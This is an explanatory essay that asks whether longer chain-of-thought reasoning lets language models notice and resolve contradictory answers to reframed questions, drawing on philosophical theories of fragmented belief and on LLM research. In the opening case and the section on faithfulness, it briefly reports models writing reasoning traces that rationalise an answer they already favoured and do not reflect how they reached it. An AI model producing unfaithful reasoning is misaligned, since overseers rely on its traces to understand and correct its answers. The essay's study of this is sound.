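# Whether extended chain-of-thought reasoning reconciles a model's inconsistent beliefs

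## Beliefs, framings and reasoning models

A language model can contradict itself when someone asks the same question in a different way. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro and, in separate conversations, whether the Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, so the correct answers are No and Yes. The model answered No to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and No to the second in 126 of 200.

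The model wrote out some reasoning before each answer. In a typical run, it compared hemispheres on the first question and correctly concluded that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of a place in the southern one. On the reversed question, it did not mention hemispheres and wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each passage looks passable on its own. Newer models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, so it is natural to hope that they would compare hemispheres on the reversed question too.

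The two questions are different framings of the same matter. A framing is a way of asking a question, and changing it should not change the correct answer. Reversing a comparison does change the correct word from No to Yes, but the underlying fact stays the same, so two answers agree when they imply the same fact.

### What it means for a model to believe something

Interpretationism is the philosophical view that a system believes something if attributing that belief to it, along with other beliefs and some desires, predicts its behaviour well enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes this as a working standard and tests whether one inferred degree of belief predicts a model's answers to many different prompts. A belief in this sense is a disposition to answer and act as if something were true, which an observer infers from behaviour across prompts.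 Attributing such a belief to a model doesn't imply that the model is conscious, and it doesn't require finding the belief inside the network, although some philosophers want that. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for counting an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Because these include coherence, contradictory answers are a problem on either approach.

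Using many prompts matters because a single answer reveals little. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) examines nine models and shows that the same prediction can have very different amounts of evidence behind it. A model may reach a prediction by reading outcomes one at a time or by reading a summary of them. In the models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary weighed as much as a few dozen written-out observations, whether it covered 8 observations or 64. Two runs that make the same prediction now can therefore make different ones after seeing new evidence.

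The main doubt about this approach is that predicting text well is not the same as believing anything. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give the example of tracks in the snow, which carry information about which animals went by even though the snow has no beliefs. They add that belief aims at truth, whereas the internal states of a model trained only to continue text are defective only if they predict the text badly. They reply that later training can change this, because the model's states can acquire truth as an aim when human raters reward truthful answers. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that models have beliefs, but the model's two answers about the Ajay River would still contradict each other.

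Contradictions are also a problem for interpretationists. The hypothesis that Gemini 2.5 Flash believes the salt flat lies to the south correctly predicts at most 272 of its 400 answers, while the hypothesis that it just tends to answer No to this kind of question correctly predicts 324. On a strict interpretationist reading, the model may not have had a belief about the salt flat's location, and reasoning that made its answers agree would be giving it one.

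Another question is whose belief it is. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider several candidates in *Where is the Mind?*. Hardware is a poor one, because a single chip can serve many conversations at once and a single conversation can pass through servers in several places. Another candidate is the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes and that every conversation with the model shares. The problem with the weights, which Beckmann and Butlin take from the philosopher David Chalmers, is that they behave so differently from one context to the next that no coherent characterisation fits them. Beckmann and Butlin think a better candidate is the instance, which is one run of the model together with the text in its context, though they also defend two candidates built on the persona that a model adopts.

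In the Ajay River case, the two contradictory answers came from different instances. The coherence norms that Hofweber and colleagues discuss forbid holding contradictory beliefs at the same time, which neither instance did. The contradiction is in the weights, as two dispositions that different prompts trigger. It becomes a problem for an instance only when the material for both answers appears in the same context. Written reasoning could cause this, since whatever a model writes becomes part of its context. Such reasoning does seem to affect an instance's beliefs. Smolin and Wilder found that instances continuing from the same reasoning gave more similar probabilities than instances that had reasoned separately about the same case.

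### Reasoning models and reasoning budgets

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the working a model writes before its final answer. Almost any capable model will produce one if the user adds a line such as "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model is one trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought without being asked.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes such training in detail. For an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company sampled 16 responses to each question and scored them by rule. A response earned one reward if its final answer was correct (the number matched, or the code passed its tests) and another if it kept to the required format. The algorithm then compared each response's reward *r* with the rewards of the other responses in its group:

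advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If all 16 responses follow the format and 4 are correct, each correct one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes text like the correct responses more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and the responses got steadily longer. The model also began to check its work and try alternatives, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often.

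Those "wait" moments are much of the reason to hope that a reasoning model would notice its own contradictions. But the group in that formula contains responses to only one question. The reward never compared an answer with the answer to the reversed question, so training could encourage consistency only indirectly, by rewarding correct answers to each question. The reward also gave no credit for reasoning that showed how the model really reached its answer.

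A reasoning budget is the amount of chain of thought a model is told or allowed to write, usually measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a blunt way to impose one, called budget forcing. If the chain of thought reaches the limit, the experimenter inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer. To make it longer, the experimenter suppresses that marker and appends "Wait". An experimenter can also just ask for a certain amount of reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave Claude and open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) a maximum number of tokens, such as 1,024 or 4,096, and set OpenAI's models to low, medium or high. Larger budgets produced longer chains of thought, but the correlation was modest, so they plotted their results against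 the number of tokens the models actually wrote.

They also measured natural reasoning length, which is how long a model happens to reason on a given run when its budget is fixed. They left budgets out of the prompt, ran each question five times, ranked the responses from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank.

Setting a reasoning budget and comparing runs by their natural length measure different things. With a budget, the experimenter chooses which runs get more reasoning, so a difference in the answers is an effect of the budget (or of the wording that asked for it). Natural length depends on how the run goes. A run may be long because it went wrong early and kept backtracking, in which case the confusion caused both the length and the bad answer. Ranking runs within a question controls for some questions being harder than others, but not for this confusion. Budgets have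 their own weakness, since a model pushed past the point where it would have stopped may behave in ways it never otherwise would.

It is hard to set a precise reasoning budget for the leading models of late 2026. OpenAI's developer guide describes an "effort" setting that guides how much a model thinks, but the model still adapts to the task and may write anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept the setting "none", so experimenters have no version of it without reasoning to compare against. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.2 determines when and how much to think, and a request for a fixed token budget or for no thinking returns an error. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that at low effort, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks where speed matters most. "Is X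 south of Y?" is a very simple task, so an experimenter who compares low effort with high may be comparing no reasoning with some, and has to check the token counts to know. OpenAI's interface reports the token count but does not return the reasoning text, so an outsider can see that a model reasoned for longer but not whether the reasoning identified a conflict.

### Accuracy, consistency, repeatability and faithfulness

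Suppose X is larger than Y. Someone runs a model ten times on "Is X larger than Y?" and gets Yes nine times. They also run it ten times on "Is Y larger than X?" and get Yes eight times.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. The model gave nine correct answers to the first question and two to the second, so its accuracy was 11 out of 20, or 55%.

Repeatability is how consistently a model answers the same prompt across many runs. A simple measure is the share of runs that give the most common answer. Here the shares are 90% and 80%, which average 85%.

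Cross-framing consistency is agreement between a model's answers to the same question in different framings. Pairing each run of one framing with each run of the other gives 100 pairs. In 18 of them (9 × 2) both answers imply that X is larger, and in 8 (1 × 8) both imply that Y is. The answers in the other 74 pairs contradict each other, so consistency is only 26%, even though the model's answers are highly repeatable within each framing.

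Counting answers cannot measure faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer. Nine Yeses to one question and eight to the other could mean that the model leans towards Yes and its traces cite whatever sizes support that answer. The same counts could also arise if the wording of each question made the model recall different sizes and the traces accurately reported what it recalled.

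Perfect accuracy on both questions would guarantee perfect repeatability and consistency, but a repeatable, consistent model can still be inaccurate. A model that always took Y to be the larger would be perfectly consistent and always wrong. Because consistency doesn't depend on accuracy, it can be measured without an answer key, which makes it useful for forecasts and opinions. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) scored accuracy and coherence separately in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They counted a model as incoherent if it agreed that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird, but denied that blackbirds have wings. They warn that question-answering gives only a narrow view of what a model believes.

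Now let the model reason for longer. Here are some of the things that could happen to the numbers:

| Outcome | Yes to "Is X larger than Y?" | Yes to "Is Y larger than X?" | Accuracy | Repeatability | Cross-framing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 | 8 | 55% | 85% | 26% |
| Settles on the truth | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Settles on the falsehood | 0 | 10 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
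| Defends Yes every time | 10 | 10 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Answers scatter | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the scattered case, consistency nearly doubles, from 26% to 50%, even though the model has settled nothing, because two coin flips agree half the time. A rise in consistency therefore means little unless repeatability is checked too. Repeatability alone can also mislead. If the model comes to defend Yes every time, someone who only reran the same prompt would conclude that longer reasoning had made it more reliable. Faithfulness could rise or fall in any of these cases, because a longer trace has more room both for whatever influenced the answer and for arguments that played no part in it.

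Even the best outcome would have two possible explanations. The model might draft a Yes, try the question the other way round, notice that it was about to answer Yes to that as well, and work out which answer to drop. This would be reconciliation, which means noticing that two beliefs conflict and settling which to keep, so that later answers agree. But the model might instead recall the two sizes more carefully and answer each question correctly without a conflict ever arising. Both processes would produce the same table. The question is therefore whether more reasoning raises cross-framing consistency and, if so, whether it does so by reconciliation.

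## Why a mind can hold conflicting beliefs without noticing

People also contradict themselves when the same matter comes up in different circumstances. One philosophical theory, which long predates language models, is that belief is fragmented. A mind holds its beliefs in several parts, each of which is consistent, and different circumstances call up different parts. The conflict between parts shows up only when the person considers them together, which may not happen for years.

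### A street and a railway

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), used himself as the example. He once believed three things about Princeton, where he taught:

- Nassau Street runs roughly east-west.
- The nearby railway runs roughly north-south.
- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

Lewis believed that the street ran roughly east-west, that the railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three can't. By "roughly" Lewis meant to within 20 degrees, so the first two beliefs imply an angle of at least 50 degrees between the street and the railway (90 − 20 − 20), while the third allows at most 20.

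Someone who checked Lewis's beliefs two at a time would therefore have missed the conflict, because each pair was consistent. To find it, they would have had to use all three beliefs, for example by working out that a railway parallel to an east-west street must run east-west, and then comparing that with the belief that it runs north-south.

Lewis explained this by saying that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments. One contained the belief that Nassau Street ran east-west, another contained the belief that the railway ran north-south, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Different situations activated different fragments, but never the whole system at once. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Andy Egan (2021) imagines how such a person would behave. When someone on Nassau Street asks him which way is north, he points at right angles to the street. On the train, he points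 along the track. To get from the street to the railway, he always sets off at right angles to the street, which works well enough.

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so someone who reasoned classically from contradictory beliefs could end up believing everything. Some logicians therefore proposed a weaker logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Lewis preferred to restrict which premises can be used together. He was inclined to think that classical logic holds without exception inside each fragment, but that an inference from premises in different fragments can lead to a conclusion that belongs to none of them. Joining beliefs from different fragments with "and" is such an inference, so Lewis could believe each of his three sentences without believing the impossible sentence that combines them.

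### Several belief states instead of one

Robert Stalnaker used fragments to help with a different problem. Philosophers often model what someone believes as a set of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could be that the person has not ruled out. The person believes P if P is true in every world in the set. If P and "if P then Q" are both true in every world in the set, then Q is too, so the person also believes Q. This model implies that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, but real people often miss such consequences, as they do in mathematics.

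Part of Stalnaker's solution was to give each person several belief states, each with its own set of possible worlds. If P belongs to one state and "if P then Q" belongs to another, Q need not belong to either. This also allows for contradictory beliefs. No possible world fits all three of Lewis's beliefs, so a single set would be empty. With two states, one set can contain worlds where the street and the railway both run east-west, and the other worlds where both run north-south.

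Egan argues that positing a single, inconsistent belief state instead would predict the wrong behaviour. In some places Lewis acted like someone with one consistent picture of the town, and in other places like someone with another. He didn't choose directions at random or read up on exotic geometries, as someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible might. Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer, and Egan, following Seth Yalcin, suggests thinking of it as an atlas.

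Location isn't always enough to determine which belief state guides someone's behavior. Egan retells Stalnaker's example of a chess player who plays expertly while sincerely giving terrible advice to the people at the next board. The player's moves and advice come from different belief states at the same moment. To predict what someone like this will do, an observer has to know the task as well as the location.

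Egan also argues that a divided mind is sometimes more rational than a unified one. Someone who forms some beliefs unreliably can limit the damage by keeping those beliefs separate from the rest. A philosophy student convinced that there is no causation can argue for this in seminars without letting it affect how they play billiards. Consistent beliefs can also fit the evidence worse than inconsistent ones. If the evidence strongly supports P, a person torn between believing P and suspending judgement is better off than one who consistently believes that P is false.

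Conflicting beliefs also occur outside invented cases. Fischer and colleagues (2026) study the conflicting beliefs ordinary people hold about how vision works, and conclude that there is no single common-sense conception of vision.

### What information is available for which task

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare an ordinary phone book with a reverse phone book, which has the same listings sorted by number. Both contain the same information, but someone with the reverse book can find out at once who has the number 545-3899, while someone with the ordinary book might have to read hundreds of pages. To predict what a person will do, we therefore need to know both what information they have and which of it they can access immediately for the task at hand.

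Elga and Rayo record this in an access table, which lists the information available in each circumstance. The rows below cover two of their cases and Lewis's.

| Person | Circumstance | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Hears his neighbour's name, Beatrice Ogden, and has to give her apartment | She lives in 23-H |
| Jack | Hears "23-H" and has to give the name | Nothing relevant |
| A witness | Picks the culprit out of a line-up | He had a thin, bearded face |
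| A witness | Helps a police artist to sketch him | He had a fat, beardless face |
| Lewis | Walks along Nassau Street | The street and the railway run east-west |
| Lewis | Rides the train | The street and the railway run north-south |

Jack has a gap in one row, whereas the witness's rows conflict. She is confident both times, so it would be wrong to describe her as unsure whether the culprit had a beard, or to average her answers into a 50% belief that he did. Saying that she believes both things is closer to the truth, but it would be equally true of a second witness who picked beardless men out of line-ups and helped to sketch bearded ones. The table distinguishes the two witnesses because their rows are swapped.

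Philosophers disagree about what such a person believes. Elga and Rayo quote a principle from Stalnaker that someone believes P if any one of their belief states entails P. By that principle, the witness believes that the culprit had a beard and also believes that he didn't. Elga and Rayo prefer to ask whether the table predicts enough of the behaviour that ordinary people associate with a belief. By that standard, the witness may not clearly have either belief. The table makes the same predictions on both views.

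Thought alone can also change the rows. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people have to think about it, even though they already know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. Elga and Rayo think that solving the puzzle makes old information available for a new task, rather than giving people new information.

### Do fragments explain too easily?

A theorist who is free to add fragments can fit any behaviour. If a person answers a question oddly, the theorist adds a fragment for that question. Aaron Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* (2014) that there is a deeper problem. To predict what a fragmented person will do, the theorist has to know which fragment is active. But as far as Norby can see, a fragment is active just when the person is disposed to act on the beliefs in it. The rule that people act on a belief when its fragment is active then amounts to the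 rule that people act on a belief when they act on it.

Norby argues that if psychologists discovered what triggers each belief, the triggers would be enough to make the predictions, and the fragments would be unnecessary. Someone who can't remember the capital of Oregon may recall it when given the letters "Sal", and a theory of memory can explain this by the cue, without dividing the person's beliefs into compartments. He also thinks that the fragmentation theory counts too many things as beliefs. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. You act as though the tooth were gold during that conversation, but you don't believe it.

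Elga and Rayo respond to the worry about too many rows by limiting how finely an access table divides circumstances. The divisions should be fine enough to capture most of what a person is disposed to do, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, instead treat fragmentation as a matter of how the mind stores information, so a theory of it would be right or wrong about something other than behaviour. Egan doesn't choose between these constraints, but he accepts that some constraint is urgently needed and that some possible behaviour should count against attributing beliefs at all. Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) finds fragmentation models more promising than models that use impossible situations, but still a crude simplification.

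These replies succeed when a few fragments predict many things. An observer could infer Lewis's two fragments from where he points for north in each place and from his habit of setting off at right angles to the street to reach the railway, which shows that he takes the two to be parallel. The observer could then predict that, if asked on Nassau Street, Lewis will say the railway runs east-west. A theory with a separate fragment for every question makes no such prediction. Norby is still right that the fragmentation theory has to get its triggers from somewhere else.

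The Ajay River answers show where this limit falls for language models. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No in 126 runs and didn't in the other 74. The prompt was identical every time, so the two groups of runs started in the same circumstances. A fragmentationist could treat the first few words of each chain of thought as a new circumstance, since those words vary from run to run, but then the rows would multiply in the way that makes the theory trivial. Fragments might explain why two framings usually get different answers, but they are a poor explanation of why one framing gets different answers on different runs.

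### The cost of checking everything

Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that nobody, however careful, could check every belief against all the others. The textbook method is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the basic propositions. The beliefs are consistent if at least one line makes all of them true. Each added proposition doubles the number of lines, so *n* independent propositions need 2ⁿ.

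Cherniak imagined a computer that tests beliefs for consistency with a truth table, checking each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. In 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it would check roughly 10⁴¹ lines. The table for just 138 independent propositions has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, so the computer would not finish it. Each additional proposition doubles the number of lines, and people believe far more than 138 things.

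Truth tables are a clumsy method, so their slowness doesn't prove that checking has to be slow. The general problem, which computer scientists call propositional satisfiability, is to determine whether any combination of true and false makes all the statements in a set true. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that it is NP-complete, so a method guaranteed to solve every case quickly would also quickly solve many other problems, such as ones in scheduling and circuit design, whose answers are easy to check but apparently hard to find. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Still, many cases are easy, and software often solves very large ones by exploiting their structure. Some large sets of beliefs may therefore be easy to check, but a thinker can't count on a method that is quick for every set.

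Satisfiability is easy to check if each constraint links at most two propositions, but it becomes NP-complete once constraints can link three. Lewis's conflict involves a constraint on three propositions, since "the street runs east-west", "the railway runs north-south" and "they are parallel" cannot all be true. A purely propositional check would miss this conflict unless someone first added that geometric fact as a constraint.

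Checking only pairs takes much less work. A person with 1,000 beliefs has 499,500 pairs to compare (1,000 × 999 / 2), which would take almost six days without sleep at one pair per second. A computer could compare them almost instantly, but checking pairs would not catch Lewis's mistake, because it involves three beliefs. Checking all of the groups of three, about 166 million, would take a person more than five years at the same speed, and some conflicts only appear when four or more beliefs are considered together.

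The feasible alternative is to check only the beliefs that the current task uses. Suppose someone divides 1,000 independent propositions into 100 fragments of 10. A truth table for one fragment has 1,024 lines, so all 100 tables together have 102,400. A single table for the whole collection would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lines, a number with 302 digits. Most tasks use only one or two fragments, so the person rarely needs all 100 tables.

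Fragmentation saves work because the person doesn't compare beliefs across fragments. Each fragment of 10 contains 45 pairs, so the 100 fragments contain 4,500 of the 499,500 pairs. The other 495,000, or about 99%, go unchecked, as does every larger group of beliefs that spans more than one fragment. Most of these comparisons would have been a waste of time. Egan points out that a driver in Baltimore doesn't need beliefs about the streets of New Brunswick, so keeping the two apart does little harm. Checking within fragments works well when beliefs that bear on the same task are in the same fragment.

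People sometimes fail to recall a relevant belief when they need it. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a thunderstorm cut off the power, so the friend went to check email on the computer instead. The friend knew that the computer needed electricity, but didn't think of this when deciding what to do next. Lewis's inconsistency was harder to notice, because the beliefs he used on Nassau Street were consistent with each other, as were the ones he used on the train. He could have checked the beliefs he was using every day without finding anything wrong.

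### When deliberation can repair a conflict

If this theory is right, the amount of thinking matters less than which beliefs it brings to mind. Lewis could stand on Nassau Street and spend an hour working out which way the railway runs. If he starts from his beliefs that the street runs east-west and that the railway is parallel to it, he will conclude that the railway runs east-west. He won't find a mistake by checking his steps, because the reasoning is valid. He will end the hour more confident, but his beliefs will still conflict. He can resolve the conflict only if something, perhaps a memory of looking out of the train, also brings to mind his belief that the railway runs north-south while he is still considering his beliefs about the street.

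Deliberation can provide such a reminder by itself. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) model a person as having a separate set of degrees of belief for each choice they might face. They assume that further batches of obvious logical information become available as the person's attention shifts. One thought can therefore make the next one available, as when someone runs through endings until they hit on "dreamt". But attention can also stay within a single fragment, in which case thinking longer doesn't help.

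Having both fragments in view is necessary, but it may not be enough. The article *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts fragmentation with another approach to limited access, based on how people process representations. Someone can have every premise in front of them and still miss what follows because working it out takes effort. They must then notice the conflict and decide which beliefs to keep. Egan calls this defragmentation. He thinks it reasonable to compare the evidence for the conflicting beliefs and drop the one with less support, but he knows of no general theory of how to do it well. Hofweber and colleagues observe that the norms of coherence may require a change without specifying how to make it.

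Once Lewis had put the two fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast-southwest, an answer he could not have reached from either fragment alone. He kept the belief that the fragments shared and gave up both of his compass directions, each of which was off by about 45 degrees.

A conflict can also disappear without this kind of deliberation. Suppose Lewis had seen a street map showing that Nassau Street runs northeast-southwest, and a month later a railway map showing that the track does too. Each map would have corrected one fragment. He would then have given the same answer on the street and on the train, without ever knowing that his answers used to conflict.

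## How written reasoning could reconcile separate beliefs

A language model's contradictory answers could also come to agree in either of these ways. The hope for longer reasoning is that it works like Lewis's own discovery, by bringing the conflicting beliefs together. The argument for this has four premises. In the Ajay River case they would be:

1. Retrieval: while reasoning about whether the salt flat lies south of the river, the model calls up what it would say about whether the river lies south of the salt flat.
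2. Detection: it notices that it was about to answer No to both questions and that both answers can't be right.
3. Decision: it uses evidence, such as which hemisphere each place is in, to work out which answer to drop, instead of keeping whichever came first.
4. Carry-over: other framings and later runs reach the same result.

How plausible these are depends partly on why models have conflicting beliefs in the first place.

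### Where the conflicts come from

Models learn from text by many authors, who disagree. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) modeled this with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small language model on them without author labels.

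The trained model's articles contradicted one another, but each read as if it had a single author. Of the articles it generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only an O-type author. Andreas could predict the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time.

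This model was trained to predict the next proposition, and resolving the disagreement would not have helped it do that. If it had settled on the A-type beliefs, it would have predicted the B-type articles badly. Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect such a model, as a whole, to believe anything about a disputed proposition, because the beliefs belong to the writers it imitates. Later training that rewards correct answers does favour one side of a disagreement, but it does so directly only on the questions it includes.

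Disagreement between authors can't explain every conflict, since presumably nobody has ever written that a salt flat in Argentina lies north of a river in India. A model may also hold conflicting beliefs because it learns the same thing several times without connecting the copies. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested this by writing English text in up to eight codes. They copied the model's vocabulary once for each code, so "apple" in one code and "apple" in another were unrelated symbols. A model that learned that the codes were equivalent could have learned English once and used it for all of them. But with eight codes, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach a particular level of predictive accuracy as it needed with one code.

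Howe and Wingate then added passages that appeared first in one code and then in another. The models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly, but they still learned each code separately, and for most numbers of codes they predicted ordinary text no better than before. The network did have room for a shared solution, because when Howe and Wingate gave every copy of a word the same starting representation, having several codes no longer made prediction worse.

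They found something similar with facts about 15,000 invented people, which they wrote both as biographies and as questions with answers. A model trained only on the biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts in them, but a model trained on both formats recalled just 18.8%, though it answered almost all of the questions. If it had stored each fact once and used it for both formats, adding the questions should not have lowered its recall of the biographies so much.

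The copies in these experiments came from consistent data, so the experiments show that the copies are separate, not that they contradict each other. Contradictions can arise later, because correcting one copy can leave the other unchanged. Howe and Wingate's largest model had about a billion parameters, and they accept that the effect may disappear in larger models. But they cite evidence that leading models, when they answer without reasoning, often fail to recall a fact in one language if Wikipedia records it only in another.

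### Writing out the missing step

To combine related facts that it has stored separately, a model has to get from one to the other. Researchers have tested this with two-hop questions, where answering one question requires first answering another. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on facts about invented characters. Some training examples stated that Russ is married to Hay, and others that Hay was born in a city named Showing. The researchers then asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse. The models usually answered such questions correctly when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though they knew both facts and had been trained on the combined answers for 450 other sets of characters.

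Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in the name that connects the two facts. Learning about Russ's marriage trains the network to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning about Hay's birthplace trains it to respond to "Hay" as an input. The internal signal that makes the network output a name may not be one it can use to look up other facts. Once the model writes the name down, it can read the name as an input, like any other word in its context.

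Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence for this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer network on symbolic facts and examined how it combined two of them. The lower layers correctly identified the entity linking the two facts. The upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output, so they couldn't use that entity to look up the second fact unless that fact had already appeared as the second step of a combination in training. The researchers then had the network pass its results through the same layers twice, so that the layers that had learned to look up facts could use the linking entity. This largely fixed the failure.

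Models could sometimes combine facts without writing out their reasoning. Balesni and colleagues found that they sometimes succeeded if the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. Accuracy was also about 20% when an invented fact led to a real one, as in a question about who created a fictional person's favourite programming language. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that the best models succeeded 80% of the time when the middle step was a country but only 5% when it was a year.

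Leading models have since become much better at this. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions about real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing anything first. Newer models did better, especially when Greenblatt added meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question:

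| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Subramani (*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, September 2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to answer on the first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any run. For one question, the model had to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, and then name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 runs, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30%. When the question replaced "Belgrade" with a description of the city as the furthest-downstream capital of its kind on the Danube, Astra's score fell to 70% and Sol's to zero.

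Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five steps silently and Sol two or three, though the estimate comes from an informal test with 24 prompts.

Broader measurements support this. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5.5, without any chain of thought, succeeds half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and that this time horizon for frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 tests from the same collection, which makes its limit hard to measure. Subramani suspects that Astra has a looped design that gives it several chances to look up facts. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' result, but Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* treats accounts of Astra's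 architecture as partly rumour.

The best models of late 2026 can often connect two well-known facts without writing anything down. Writing still helps with longer chains of reasoning and with facts that are harder to recall.

### Recalling a fact in reverse

Reversed questions are closer to the Ajay River case. A model that has learned that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* may be unable to name the director when given the title. Researchers call this the reversal curse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces it to the order of the two names in the training text. The models in its experiments understood inverse relations, and they became almost equally accurate in both directions once they had trained on both orders.

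Leading models have usually stored the facts they struggle to recall when a question is reversed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to that fact and asked it to complete the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact in both directions without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when a model had to produce the answer, but not when it could choose from a list.

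Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly. It helped with far fewer of the facts they hadn't stored, so the gains came mostly from retrieving stored information rather than from good guesses. Reasoning also cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that Gemini 2.5 Flash recalls an answer more easily after recalling related facts. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the right one. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the list with the answer removed, and it still named the right king.

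All of this supports retrieval, but unlike these questions, a question that involves a hidden conflict doesn't indicate what else to retrieve. A question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse prompts the model to identify the spouse, but nothing in "Is the salt flat south of the river?" prompts it to check how it would answer the reversed question.

Even if a model asks itself the reversed question, it may not give the answer it would give in a fresh conversation. By then its context contains reasoning about the original question, and models learn to continue a text consistently with what its author has already said, as Andreas's did. Lewis had the same problem when he thought about the railway while on Nassau Street. A model that checks itself this way could conclude that its beliefs don't conflict when a new conversation would show that they do.

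### Noticing the conflict

Even if the model writes down both answers, it still has to compare them, and models don't automatically connect statements in the same context. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models three people's birth years, followed by three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and then asked about a birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens, were right about half the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text accompanied the statements. These models had been trained only to predict text.

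Today's leading models could easily answer Allen-Zhu's question, so they probably don't lack the ability to reconcile their beliefs. The more serious objection is that their training may not encourage them to look for contradictions. A third of the authors in Andreas's encyclopedia contradicted themselves, and a model that predicted those authors well had to leave their contradictions uncorrected. Training on correct answers does more to encourage a model to check its work, but as with DeepSeek-R1, the reward may never involve comparing its answers to different questions.

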